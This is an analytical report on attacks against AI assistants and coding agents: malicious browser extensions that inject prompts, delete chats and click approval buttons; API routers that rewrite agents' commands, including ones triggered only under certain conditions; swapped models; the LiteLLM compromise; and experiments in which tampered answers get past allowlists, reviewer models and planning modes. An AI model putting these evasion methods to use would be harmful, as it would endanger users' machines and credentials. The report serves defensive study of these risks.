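### What a working demonstration proves

A working extension proves that an attack was possible on the versions the researchers tested. It doesn't show that criminals have used the attack, and The Hacker News reports that nobody has seen the BragJack attacks in the wild. Anyone who kept Chrome up to date was protected against the Chrome attack eight months before Forever Security published the full set of attacks.

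Such fixes take longer to reach other browsers. Trail of Bits warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that many AI browsers are weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source code they share with Chrome.

Man-in-the-Prompt probably remains more relevant than BragJack because it depends on the ordinary design of web pages rather than a particular bug. In June and July 2026, a year after LayerX's report, analysts were still finding extensions that read chats from the major assistants' pages, so the access the attack relied on still existed.

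LayerX did not report how many attempts it made or how many failed, so its demonstrations are limited evidence of how reliably the attack works. A model might refuse some questions, and a change to the page might break the extension. Neither demonstration covered getting people to install the extension. Real attackers have done this with look-alikes of legitimate AI extensions, and Microsoft found that the people behind one campaign had studied AITOPIA's branding and permission prompts to imitate them.

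### MITRE's entry on chat history

The deletion in LayerX's ChatGPT demonstration corresponds to a technique in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. The technique, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, covers attackers who delete or edit messages, or start new threads, to hide what they have done. They might be hiding a lasting change to the assistant's behaviour or an attempt to discover private information about the user.

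According to MITRE, the attacker needs the victim's login tokens or direct access to the chat interface. The ChatGPT add-ons that LayerX exposed in January 2026 collected such tokens. MITRE also notes that chat programs, especially desktop ones, often load a chat's history only when the user opens it. A prompt that someone else inserts later may therefore never appear on the user's screen.

Little evidence supports the entry, and MITRE's definition names no incident or study. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated". According to insidejob's *Thread*, a copy of a neighbouring entry, this label means that someone has shown the technique in research or controlled environments. LayerX's demonstration, which MITRE's definition doesn't cite, would meet that standard for deletion. LayerX described only what the user would see, so the provider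 might still have a record of the deleted chat.

Editing an old message, which LayerX did not demonstrate, could do a different kind of harm. The user might reread the altered message and believe it, and the model might receive it as context. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker who can insert text into an AI browser's conversation could influence decisions by planting false information in the chat history unnoticed. In the neighbouring entry of its catalogue, MITRE describes malicious instructions that stay in a thread and affect every later reply, and notes that they can last longer as models accept longer contexts.

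### A flaw in assistants or in browsers

One could object that this is an old problem with browser extensions, not a weakness of AI assistants, and that browser makers should deal with it. An extension can alter any web page it has access to. It could change the account number on a bank's payment page or send messages from someone's webmail, and the user gave it that access by installing it.

The objection seems right for a simple chat page that isn't connected to anything else, because its prompt box is no more exposed than a text box on any other site. Weizman also accepts part of the objection, calling an extension that reads pages and acts through the user's logins "already a serious compromise".

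The objection is weaker when the assistant is connected to mail, files or the computer. An extension that can run only on a chat site has no direct access to the user's inbox, but it can ask an assistant that does, and the assistant can help with the search. LayerX points out that an attacker could ask Gemini for a list of all customers or a summary of calls without copying any files. Unit 42 argues that an assistant built into the browser creates risks that traditional browsers don't have, because attackers may be able to use it to send commands to the browser's core. BragJack is the best evidence for this, since it reached the camera and local files, which goes well beyond changing a page.

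Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on 4 November 2026, extends the same reasoning from the browser to the whole computer. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their machine. Weizman showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run a program on that machine, even if the extension was installed on a different one. If an employee had signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension in their home browser could have reached the employer's files.

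Weizman argues that a logged-in web session doesn't prove that the user authorised a command on their machine. Anthropic received the report on 14 May, acknowledged it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman objects that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions have the same weakness. Both are useful because they let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine, so Anthropic can't remove that connection without removing the feature.

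The companies disagree about who is to blame. LayerX blames the AI companies, which it says "extend the trust boundary too far" in their hurry to release products. Trent describes the common flaw as poor isolation between extensions and powerful agents, which would make it a joint responsibility. Google and Microsoft both fixed their flaws with a browser update, but that doesn't settle the question because each makes both the browser and the assistant.

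A more cautious model would not by itself solve the problem. In Weizman's test, Claude hesitated before installing an unfamiliar package, but the attacker controlled the channel carrying the user's messages and could reassure Claude while posing as the user. Weizman calls this "prompt forcing". The extension also clicked the approval buttons, because they were on the same page. An approval step would protect the user only if it appeared somewhere the extension can't reach, such as a window of the desktop program.

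## What measurements of API routers and proxies found

Researchers have caught API routers changing what a model wrote. Nobody has yet reported a browser extension doing this. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent through 428 routers and found nine that replaced the model's commands with malicious ones. Other groups have checked whether routers deliver the models they advertise. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular program for running a router.

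### Why people use routers

Each provider has its own programming interface, account and bill. A router gives a developer access to models from several providers through one interface, account and bill. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) write in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* that some routers also balance the load between models and sell access at a discount.

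Other customers use resellers because they can't buy from the provider directly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in China, Russia and Iran can't reach OpenAI's API directly, and that Anthropic sells only in regions it supports. Price can also be a reason, since providers set their prices with companies in mind and students may not be able to afford them. The providers' terms forbid reselling access.

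*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenRouter's own figures of 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). It also cites an independent estimate that OpenRouter's earlier traffic was near 2% of the tokens language models process worldwide. Smaller operators can start from free templates such as New API, which has 25,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

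### What a router has to read

A router has to read each request to see which model the customer wants, and it may have to translate the request into another provider's format. It calls the provider using its own account, so the answer reaches the router first. Xie and colleagues point out that when the customer uses a coding agent, the router can read the results of the agent's tool calls and any credentials in the traffic, as well as the prompts.

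One request may pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed blog post about the Liu paper, repeats its example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller uses keys from an aggregator, the aggregator goes through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to the company hosting the model. All four can read the text, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

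### A test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account on each router and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code could do no harm. The agent did tasks randomly selected from the researchers' own set and from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, so its traffic looked like that of a developer installing packages and editing files.

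The researchers executed every returned tool call and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call so that the agent receiving it would run a command or install a package that an attacker controlled.

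The researchers also planted bait in the traffic. It included login credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that they monitored and nobody else had any reason to use, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2%) |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
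| Planted AWS credentials later used | 0 | 17 (4.25%) |
| Planted wallet drained | 0 | 1 (0.25%) |

The two conditional routers are among the eight free ones in the first row. In total, 9 of 428 routers (about 2.1%) injected code, which is response tampering. The stolen credentials are evidence of eavesdropping, because someone must have copied them from the traffic to use them. It isn't clear from the counts alone how far the groups overlap, so between 17 and 26 of the free routers did something malicious.

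The injection rate was slightly higher among paid routers than free ones, but one case in 28 is weak evidence. If the 28 were a random sample of paid routers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 18%. The same calculation for the free routers gives about 0.9% to 3.9%. The zeros in the paid column are also weak evidence, because even if paid routers misused credentials as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time.

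Neither group was a random sample, though. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones use one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise routers and those that require an invitation. The 2% figure therefore describes cheap, public routers and can't reliably be applied to large commercial routers or to those that companies run for their own staff. It also isn't weighted by how many people use each router, and one popular malicious router could affect more people than eight obscure ones.

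### Why the true number is probably higher

One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests, then began injecting code. The other injected code only when the agent appeared to be running commands without asking its user, and only in Rust or Go projects. A tester who sent ten requests to the first router or tried the second on a Python project would have found nothing wrong.

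Liu and colleagues could send each router only a limited number of requests, so they would have missed any router that acted maliciously only under conditions those requests didn't meet. Nine is therefore a lower bound on the number of malicious routers in their sample. Testing for longer would raise the bound, but outside testing could never show that a router is honest, because the tester doesn't know which conditions might trigger malicious behavior.

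The definition also kept the count low. The researchers were looking for changes to executable commands, so they would not have counted a router that altered only the prose of an answer, such as by changing a recommended product. They would also have missed routers that quietly stored conversations, unless someone used the bait.

If a free router buys its access from another router, that second router may have made the change. Nine bad routes could therefore come from fewer than nine attackers, but customers are equally exposed either way.

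The paper also reports laboratory tests of rewritten commands and of defences on the user's side. None of the defences could prove that a router had passed on the provider's answer unchanged.

### A leaked key and decoy servers

The same paper includes two further studies of how an honest router can end up exposing its customers. In one, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked their own OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people then ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 traffic on it, and the researchers could see the content of more than seven sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At least one of these sessions contained several credentials. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator, an unrelated person, or someone further along a chain had used the key.

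For the other study, the researchers set up poorly secured relay servers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, though some of this was probably routine internet scanning. The decoys then became part of routes that real coding agents were using, and about 2 billion tokens passed through them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives the volume as roughly 13 GB.

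The researchers could now see 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, with 99 credentials in the text, and could have altered the commands in any session. In 401 sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an altered command would have run immediately. Crosley reports that the team kept only aggregate data and salted hashes, which are short codes that allow comparison without storing the text.

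The decoy study is the best evidence here about ordinary users, because the sessions belonged to people who didn't know about the researchers. It measures users' exposure, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers control such servers. An attacker with the same servers might have done much worse.

### Models sold under another name

Zhang and colleagues investigated a different complaint, that some resellers deliver a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. They use the term "shadow API" for a service that sells access to proprietary models in regions the provider blocks, using the seller's own credentials and without documenting where requests go. OpenRouter doesn't meet this definition because it discloses its routing.

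To find such services, the team searched the published code of papers from two 2024 research conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until it found nothing new. The search found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

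The identity tests, run between September and December 2025, covered only three popular services, with eight models from each. The team used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the closest match was not the advertised model. The study's headline figure of 45.83% comes from these tests and doesn't cover the other 14 services.

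The team tested LLMmap on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly reported a swap 3% of the time when there was none, and it missed 5% of real swaps. At that error rate, 24 endpoints with no swap would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the tool's errors are unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

The failures are harder to interpret. Some are consistent with a service substituting a cheaper model. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with what looked like its ordinary chat model. But at least four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two services' GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real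 GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, where a model that small would be expected to do far worse. LLMmap may have picked the nearest entry in its database when the true model wasn't there.

The other headline figure, a performance difference of up to 47.21%, is a gap in percentage points. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services. All three nevertheless passed the identity test for this model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, but they can't confirm this. The drop was almost the same at three separately run services, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or default setting.

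In a regression on 24 data points, they also found that a higher price didn't predict better accuracy. That is too little data to support their claim to have refuted the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, but it does mean buyers have no evidence that paying more protects them.

### A swapped model and an altered answer

Swapping the model (a failure of authenticity) leaves different evidence from changing its answer (response tampering). Liu and colleagues could recognise altered answers because a command leading to an attacker's server is suspicious whichever model supposedly wrote it. Zhang and colleagues compared the style and accuracy of many answers, a method that can reveal a substitute model but wouldn't catch a router that occasionally edited a sentence.

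A router can also tamper with the prompt without changing the model. For example, it can save money on a long conversation by dropping older turns from the history the client sends. This is tampering whatever the motive, because the model receives less than the user sent.

Lin and colleagues looked for signs of this in ten unnamed commercial gateways. They held 25-turn conversations in which the user gave the model an identity and stated a preference, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both at the end. Through OpenAI's own API, GPT-4o passed all three memory checks in all five runs. Through one gateway, it passed them in three, one and two of the five runs, respectively. The gateway may have cut the history or used a weaker model, and the test can't distinguish the two. The test also works less well for weaker models, since GPT-4o-mini often failed the last two checks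 even on OpenAI's API.

Lin and colleagues' results on model identity varied as widely as those in the shadow API study. Their classifier recognised 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered the model, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, so the test could not distinguish at least one of them from the official service. Most gateways charged GPT-4o customers what their published prices implied, but one charged 63% more. They treat these results as a snapshot because a gateway can change its routing at any time.

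### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies use to run their own routers and that other programs include as a component. The Mozilla.ai blog post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it has over 95 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which Python developers install packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

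The malicious code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. FutureSearch, which first reported the package to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines on which many companies run their software.

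The maintainers believe the attackers had stolen publishing credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases. Help Net Security instead describes dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of a legitimate one with the same name. The maintainers' account is more likely, since they had access to the release system and describe an attacker uploading files directly to PyPI. The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. In LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, the maintainers report that they and an outside firm, Veria Labs, found no sign of compromise in the previous 20 versions.

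Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues cite this incident as large-scale response tampering. That description overstates what the maintainers found. Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway, where it could in principle have reached every request and answer, but the maintainers describe only the theft of secrets and report no altered answers.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how a user with few privileges could exploit flaws in LiteLLM to take over a gateway. The attacker could then read all the conversations passing through it and rewrite the model's responses on their way to an agent, which might then run commands or open files for the attacker. Obsidian gives no case of an attacker doing this.

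Another flaw became public on 26 August 2026. Crosley explains that it let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. This threatens the company's account more than the text of its conversations, though the leaked-key study suggests that other people soon start using such keys. Crosley counts eleven published LiteLLM flaws, none of which affects version 1.97.0 or later.

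Companies often run their own gateway to avoid trusting an unknown reseller, but they still have to trust the gateway's software and everyone with an account on it.

### Developers and people who chat

Liu and colleagues caught nine routers rewriting answers in real-world use, the only such cases in this evidence. Each altered a command meant for a coding agent, where one changed line can give an attacker control of a computer. An attacker gains less by altering an answer that a person will read and may question.

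The shadow API findings mostly concern researchers and developers too. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT's own website doesn't use such a router, and is more exposed to a malicious browser extension. But they may unknowingly use one in another company's chat app, since the developer decides how the app reaches the model. None of these studies measured how many chat apps rely on routers or tested whether the routers change the text people read.

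## Controlled experiments: what altered prompts and answers do

The study of 428 routers counted how many tamper with answers, but it didn't measure how the tampering affects a person's work or a model's reply. Three groups of researchers have studied these effects by building dishonest intermediaries themselves. One group altered factual questions on their way to the model, and the models then got wrong 26% to 55% of the questions they had answered correctly in unaltered form. Two groups altered answers on their way to coding agents. In one of these studies, four widely used agents blocked none of the inserted commands. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that alters a chat assistant's answer in transit and tests whether the user notices, though several come close.

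### Altered factual questions

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 3,000 questions from three public collections (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions). The models had to answer from memory in one to three words. The researchers first asked each question normally and kept only those the model answered correctly, so that questions it already got wrong would not count as successful attacks. An attack succeeded if the model then answered the altered version wrongly.

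The simulated tamperer could add text to a question but could not see or change the answer. The researchers tried three kinds of added text. The crudest was an instruction to answer wrongly, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The second was a false statement about the subject, such as the wrong name for a Nobel prizewinner. The third was a statement unrelated to the question. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the three collections.

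| Model | Told to answer wrongly | False statement added | Unrelated statement added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.3 | 30.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5 | 23.7 | 33.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 36.4 | 43.8 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0 | 50.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.7 | 64.9 | 38.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.3 | 69.6 | 30.3 |
| Average | 55.3 | 42.9 | 26.3 |

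The instruction to answer wrongly worked best on average, but it's the hardest result to interpret. The model still had the correct fact, but it followed what looked like the user's request and couldn't detect that someone else had written it. A teacher writing a multiple-choice quiz might make the same request. A false statement is closer to real misinformation, because the model treats the error as background and repeats it.

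GPT-4o-mini did far worse than the others when told to answer wrongly. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to corrupt this way. But when they asked for an "alternative" answer instead of a wrong one, GPT-4o-mini's error rate dropped to about 23%, below GPT-4o's 31%. If GPT-4o-mini were just more obedient, it should have followed this gentler instruction more often than GPT-4o too.

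Two features of the design make it risky to generalize these results to everyday chat. The models could answer in only one to three words, so they couldn't point out a strange instruction or correct a false statement, as an assistant writing a full paragraph might. The researchers also selected questions using each model's single most probable answer but ran the attacks with the usual randomness switched on, so some errors may be ordinary variation. This matters most for the unrelated statements, where the effect was smallest. The models are also old, and the spread in the table suggests that newer ones could behave quite differently.

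### A warning based on the model's uncertainty

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The model is confident if one token gets nearly all the probability and uncertain if several share it. Fastowski and colleagues asked whether the model's confidence could reveal tampering, so that software could warn the user.

Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was a strong signal of the crudest attack. On TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o's average entropy rose from 0.09 to 0.88 when the added text told it to answer wrongly, but only to 0.12 when the added text was a false statement.

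The researchers trained classifiers to separate attacked from unattacked questions using three measures of uncertainty. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked case above a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Classifiers built to detect a single known kind of attack averaged 95% for the instruction to answer wrongly, 87% for false statements and 89% for unrelated ones. A classifier for all three kinds averaged 59%, ranging from 52% to 64% across models. The 59% figure is more relevant in practice because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

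The researchers acknowledge that even the good scores may be too high, because the unattacked examples contained only questions the model had answered correctly. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting wrong answers, whatever their cause.

Uncertainty can also fall when a model is misled. False statements misled Phi-3.5-mini more often than any other model tested, yet adding them lowered its average entropy on HotpotQA from 0.35 to 0.26. A warning triggered by high uncertainty would have missed many of the resulting wrong answers. It would also have to reach the user by a route the tamperer doesn't control, since a hostile extension or client could delete it.

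### One changed field in an agent's answer

Luo and colleagues altered answers instead of prompts. After the model answered, their test router changed one field that the coding agent would carry out. They ran it on the New API template with three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). Their abstract gives the share of mainstream agents exposed as roughly 88%, but their count of 23 out of 25 applications is 92%.

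The most realistic test used bug reports from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The reports came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems with public tests that show whether a fix works. The researchers added a hidden check for a security weakness, such as a way to bypass a login. Twelve of the 18 Django bug reports were suitable, which gave 60 runs across the five models.

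Tampering raised the share of runs that failed the hidden security check from 10.5% to 69.0%. It had a smaller effect on the public tests, which the code passed in 51.7% of altered runs and in 58% or 61% of untouched ones (the paper gives both figures).

The paper's introduction describes the result as 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing", which can't be right because only 51.7% of the runs passed the tests. Given these two percentages, between about 21% and 52% of runs both passed the tests and contained the weakness. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 69.0% is 57.6% to 77.4%.

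A larger test used 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Among altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness, while none of the unaltered ones did. The researchers had inserted the weakness themselves, so the 99.7% figure mostly shows that tests of whether a program works don't check whether it is secure. Across all tasks, including those where the model never produced a working solution, the figure was 72.6%.

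The effect also appeared outside coding. In the ASB tasks, tampering misdirected agents about twice as often as prompt injection did (89.1% against 42.6%), though Luo and colleagues say this comparison isn't like-for-like. The 89.1% is an average over the five models, with rates ranging from 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. The rate probably varies by model because these tasks take several steps, so the model sees the results of the altered action and can still refuse to continue.

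### Looking for the change afterwards

Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can detect this tampering by inspecting the answer after it arrives. A router can have the same model reword the altered answer, so the style is the model's own. A developer who checks the code changes, the transcript and the test results sees nothing that distinguishes the altered run from an unaltered one. Software that scans for dangerous content has a similar problem, because the altered code is valid and looks ordinary.

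Their tests of existing detectors support this last point. They set each detector to wrongly flag at most 5% of honest answers. A filter that flags improbable text caught 30% of the altered APPS answers and 9% of the Django ones. A classifier built to recognise prompt injection caught 2% and 9%, and a set of fixed policy rules caught none.

Defences designed for prompt injection did a little better on AgentDojo, another benchmark of agent tasks. They cut the tampering success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.6% to between 45.6% and 52.9%. But the agent's completion rate on the user's own tasks also fell by 15 to 49 percentage points, depending on the defence.

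The paper contains evidence that the change can sometimes be caught afterwards, so the broader claim that nobody can catch it is too strong. The paper's statistical test, which compares a service's answers with answers known to come from the real model, flagged 54.2% of the runs with reworded answers, at a setting that should raise false alarms about 5% of the time. Rewording also roughly doubles the number of tokens used on each altered turn, which a customer might notice on a bill. A program that examines the edits directly can also catch some of them, though it needs tuning for each project.

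A user reading one answer could not tell from any of these signals whether to trust it. They could find out from the provider's log, but someone who buys access through a router may have no provider account. Luo and colleagues conclude that the provider should sign the part of the answer that the agent executes.

### 400 planted commands in four coding agents

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested whether the agents' own safeguards in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would stop a planted command. The study used 400 handwritten malicious samples, 100 for each of four aims: running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised packages. Each sample was inserted into three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench benchmark, giving 1,200 runs per combination of settings.

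Coding agents behave differently each time they run, so comparing two fresh runs would mix the effect of the tampering with chance. The researchers dealt with this by recording an ordinary run and replaying the model's answers, with one malicious command inserted at a random point. They tried four levels of subtlety:

- The router replaced the whole answer with the malicious command.
- It added the command and left the model's explanation alone, so the text didn't mention it.
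- It added the command and rewrote the explanation to match.
- It regenerated the whole answer so that the command fitted in, leaving no visible join.

The agents blocked none of the commands, at any level. In one run, an agent assigned to fix a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database queries, downloaded and ran an unrelated script on its fourth turn without any review first. This uniform result suggests that the agents never check where a command came from, so it made no difference how well the router disguised it.

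More cautious permission settings didn't help. Claude Code has a planning mode that is supposed to only read files, but the restriction is just instructions to the model. The router inserted its command after the model had finished, so the agent ran it anyway. Some agents can have a model review risky commands before they run, but in these tests the review request went through the same router, which could tamper with the review too.

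The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode at the time, which asked the user to approve actions, because they wanted to test the software rather than a person's decisions. The 0% therefore doesn't cover a developer who reads every request and refuses the strange ones.

They also measured whether the tampering disrupted the user's task, testing only the crudest level, with Claude Code running on four models. Task success fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. The researchers infer from the task scores that a user who looks only at whether the task got done might not notice anything. That is reasonable, but the study didn't include any users.

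### Allowlists and a second model

The same study tested two more safeguards on Claude Code. One was an allowlist, which let a command run only if the internet domains and software packages it named were approved. The other was a separate model that reviewed each command before it ran. This time the reviewing model connected directly to its provider, so the router couldn't alter its verdict.

| What the router did | Blocked by the allowlist | Blocked by the reviewing model |
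| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced the whole answer | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Added a command only | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Also rewrote the explanation | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Regenerated the whole answer | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

The ranges cover four reviewing models. Going from no blocks to roughly half is a real improvement and suggests that the reviewer's separate connection matters a lot. But a router that can try again on the next turn doesn't need every command to succeed.

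Both safeguards also blocked harmless commands, which made up 30% to 44% of the commands the allowlist blocked. For the reviewing models, the harmless share ranged from 9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 53% with Kimi-2.7 Code, and it also varied with the type of tampering.

Beyond the crudest level, making the tampering subtler had little effect on the reviewers. Qwen3.6-Plus blocked about 51% whether or not the router rewrote the explanation, and Kimi-2.7 Code did slightly better against the subtlest version than against the plain added command. The reviewers were judging the command itself, which was hostile however convincing the explanation. Edits to existing files never triggered a review, so the reviewers did not see 49 of the 400 samples.

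An allowlist can't catch most planted bugs either, because the flawed code may not name any domain or package to check against the list.

### Changing the question compared with changing the answer

When an intermediary alters the question, the model still writes the answer, so it can refuse, correct a false claim or ignore an irrelevant one. How often it does so depends partly on its training, which is why error rates differ so much between models in Fastowski and colleagues' experiment. When the intermediary alters the answer, better training can't protect it because the model has already finished. Replacing the model behind Claude Code with any of four others made no difference to how many planted commands got through.

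Luo and colleagues tested both directions under the same conditions, though they included altered questions only as a reference point:

| Measure | Question altered | Answer altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASB tasks misdirected | 98.9% | 89.1% |
| Django runs that failed the security check | 55.6% | 69.0% |
| Django runs that passed the public tests | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Test-passing APPS solutions with the weakness | 0% | 99.7% |
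| Runs flagged by the statistical test | 90.0% | 54.2% |

Altering the answer wasn't always more effective than altering the question. On ASB, altering the question worked almost every time, and the models refused only 9.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for direct prompt injection. A model's ability to refuse gives little protection if the altered request looks ordinary and the model carries it out. On APPS, altering the question never produced the weakness. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it's hard to predict which result would hold for a new kind of task.

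An attacker who alters the answer can insert anything the receiving software will accept, while altering the question yields only what the model can write and does not refuse to write. Altering the question may still be enough if the attacker wants a misleading answer about a medicine or a political candidate, since the model will produce a fluent wrong answer by itself.

The two research groups disagree about whether altered questions or altered answers are easier to detect. Fastowski and colleagues argue that altered questions are harder for users to spot, because the model writes the whole answer in its own voice, while an edited answer may contain a clumsy passage. Luo and colleagues' results weaken this argument, since a router can have the model smooth over its edits, and their statistical test flagged altered questions far more often than altered answers. The disagreement may be smaller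 than it looks, because Fastowski and colleagues are talking about a person reading one answer, while the statistical test compares many answers with a reference. Neither group tested human readers.

### What laboratory rates leave out

Every percentage in these experiments applies only when a hostile intermediary is already in place and has decided to tamper. Estimating how often this happens to people would also require knowing how much traffic passes through hostile intermediaries and how often they tamper. Tampering could be very rare despite the 99.7% on APPS and the complete failure of the four agents.

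The choice of attacks can also raise or lower the rates. The 400 malicious samples are divided evenly between four aims, but real attackers presumably prefer some aims to others. The researchers call their dataset "a measurement instrument rather than a prevalence estimate". Luo and colleagues kept only the Django issues where they could reliably force an edit. The four agents faced only three programming problems, and each combination of sample and problem ran once.

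Real attackers might do better or worse than these researchers. They can wait for a valuable target, and one router in the market study seemed to wait for agents that ran commands without approval. They can also adapt to defences they have seen. But they have to avoid getting caught over months of use by many customers, while a laboratory router only has to work for one run.

The experiments are better evidence about defences. If a safeguard fails in a laboratory, where researchers know exactly what they changed, there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere. The failure of permission modes is a good example because it results from how the agents are built, not from the particular commands.

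### Whether people notice

The closest thing to an experiment on altered answers is a trial with doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases in the summer of 2025, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

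Doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The trial measured how much the errors hurt the doctors' work, not whether the doctors spotted them.

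People without medical training may be easier to mislead. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they were willing to act on the AI answers.

Programmers have also accepted bad answers. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 30 professional developers worked on three programming tasks with a chat-style coding tool, a code-completion tool or no tool. The researchers had rigged the tools to suggest insecure code. Developers with the chat-style tool accepted the planted code in 70% to 90% of instances. The researchers corrupted the tool itself rather than the connection to it, but in both cases the developer receives insecure code from an assistant they trust. Developers may have become more or less careful since the study.

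Other experiments changed the model's instructions, so they resemble prompt tampering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher.

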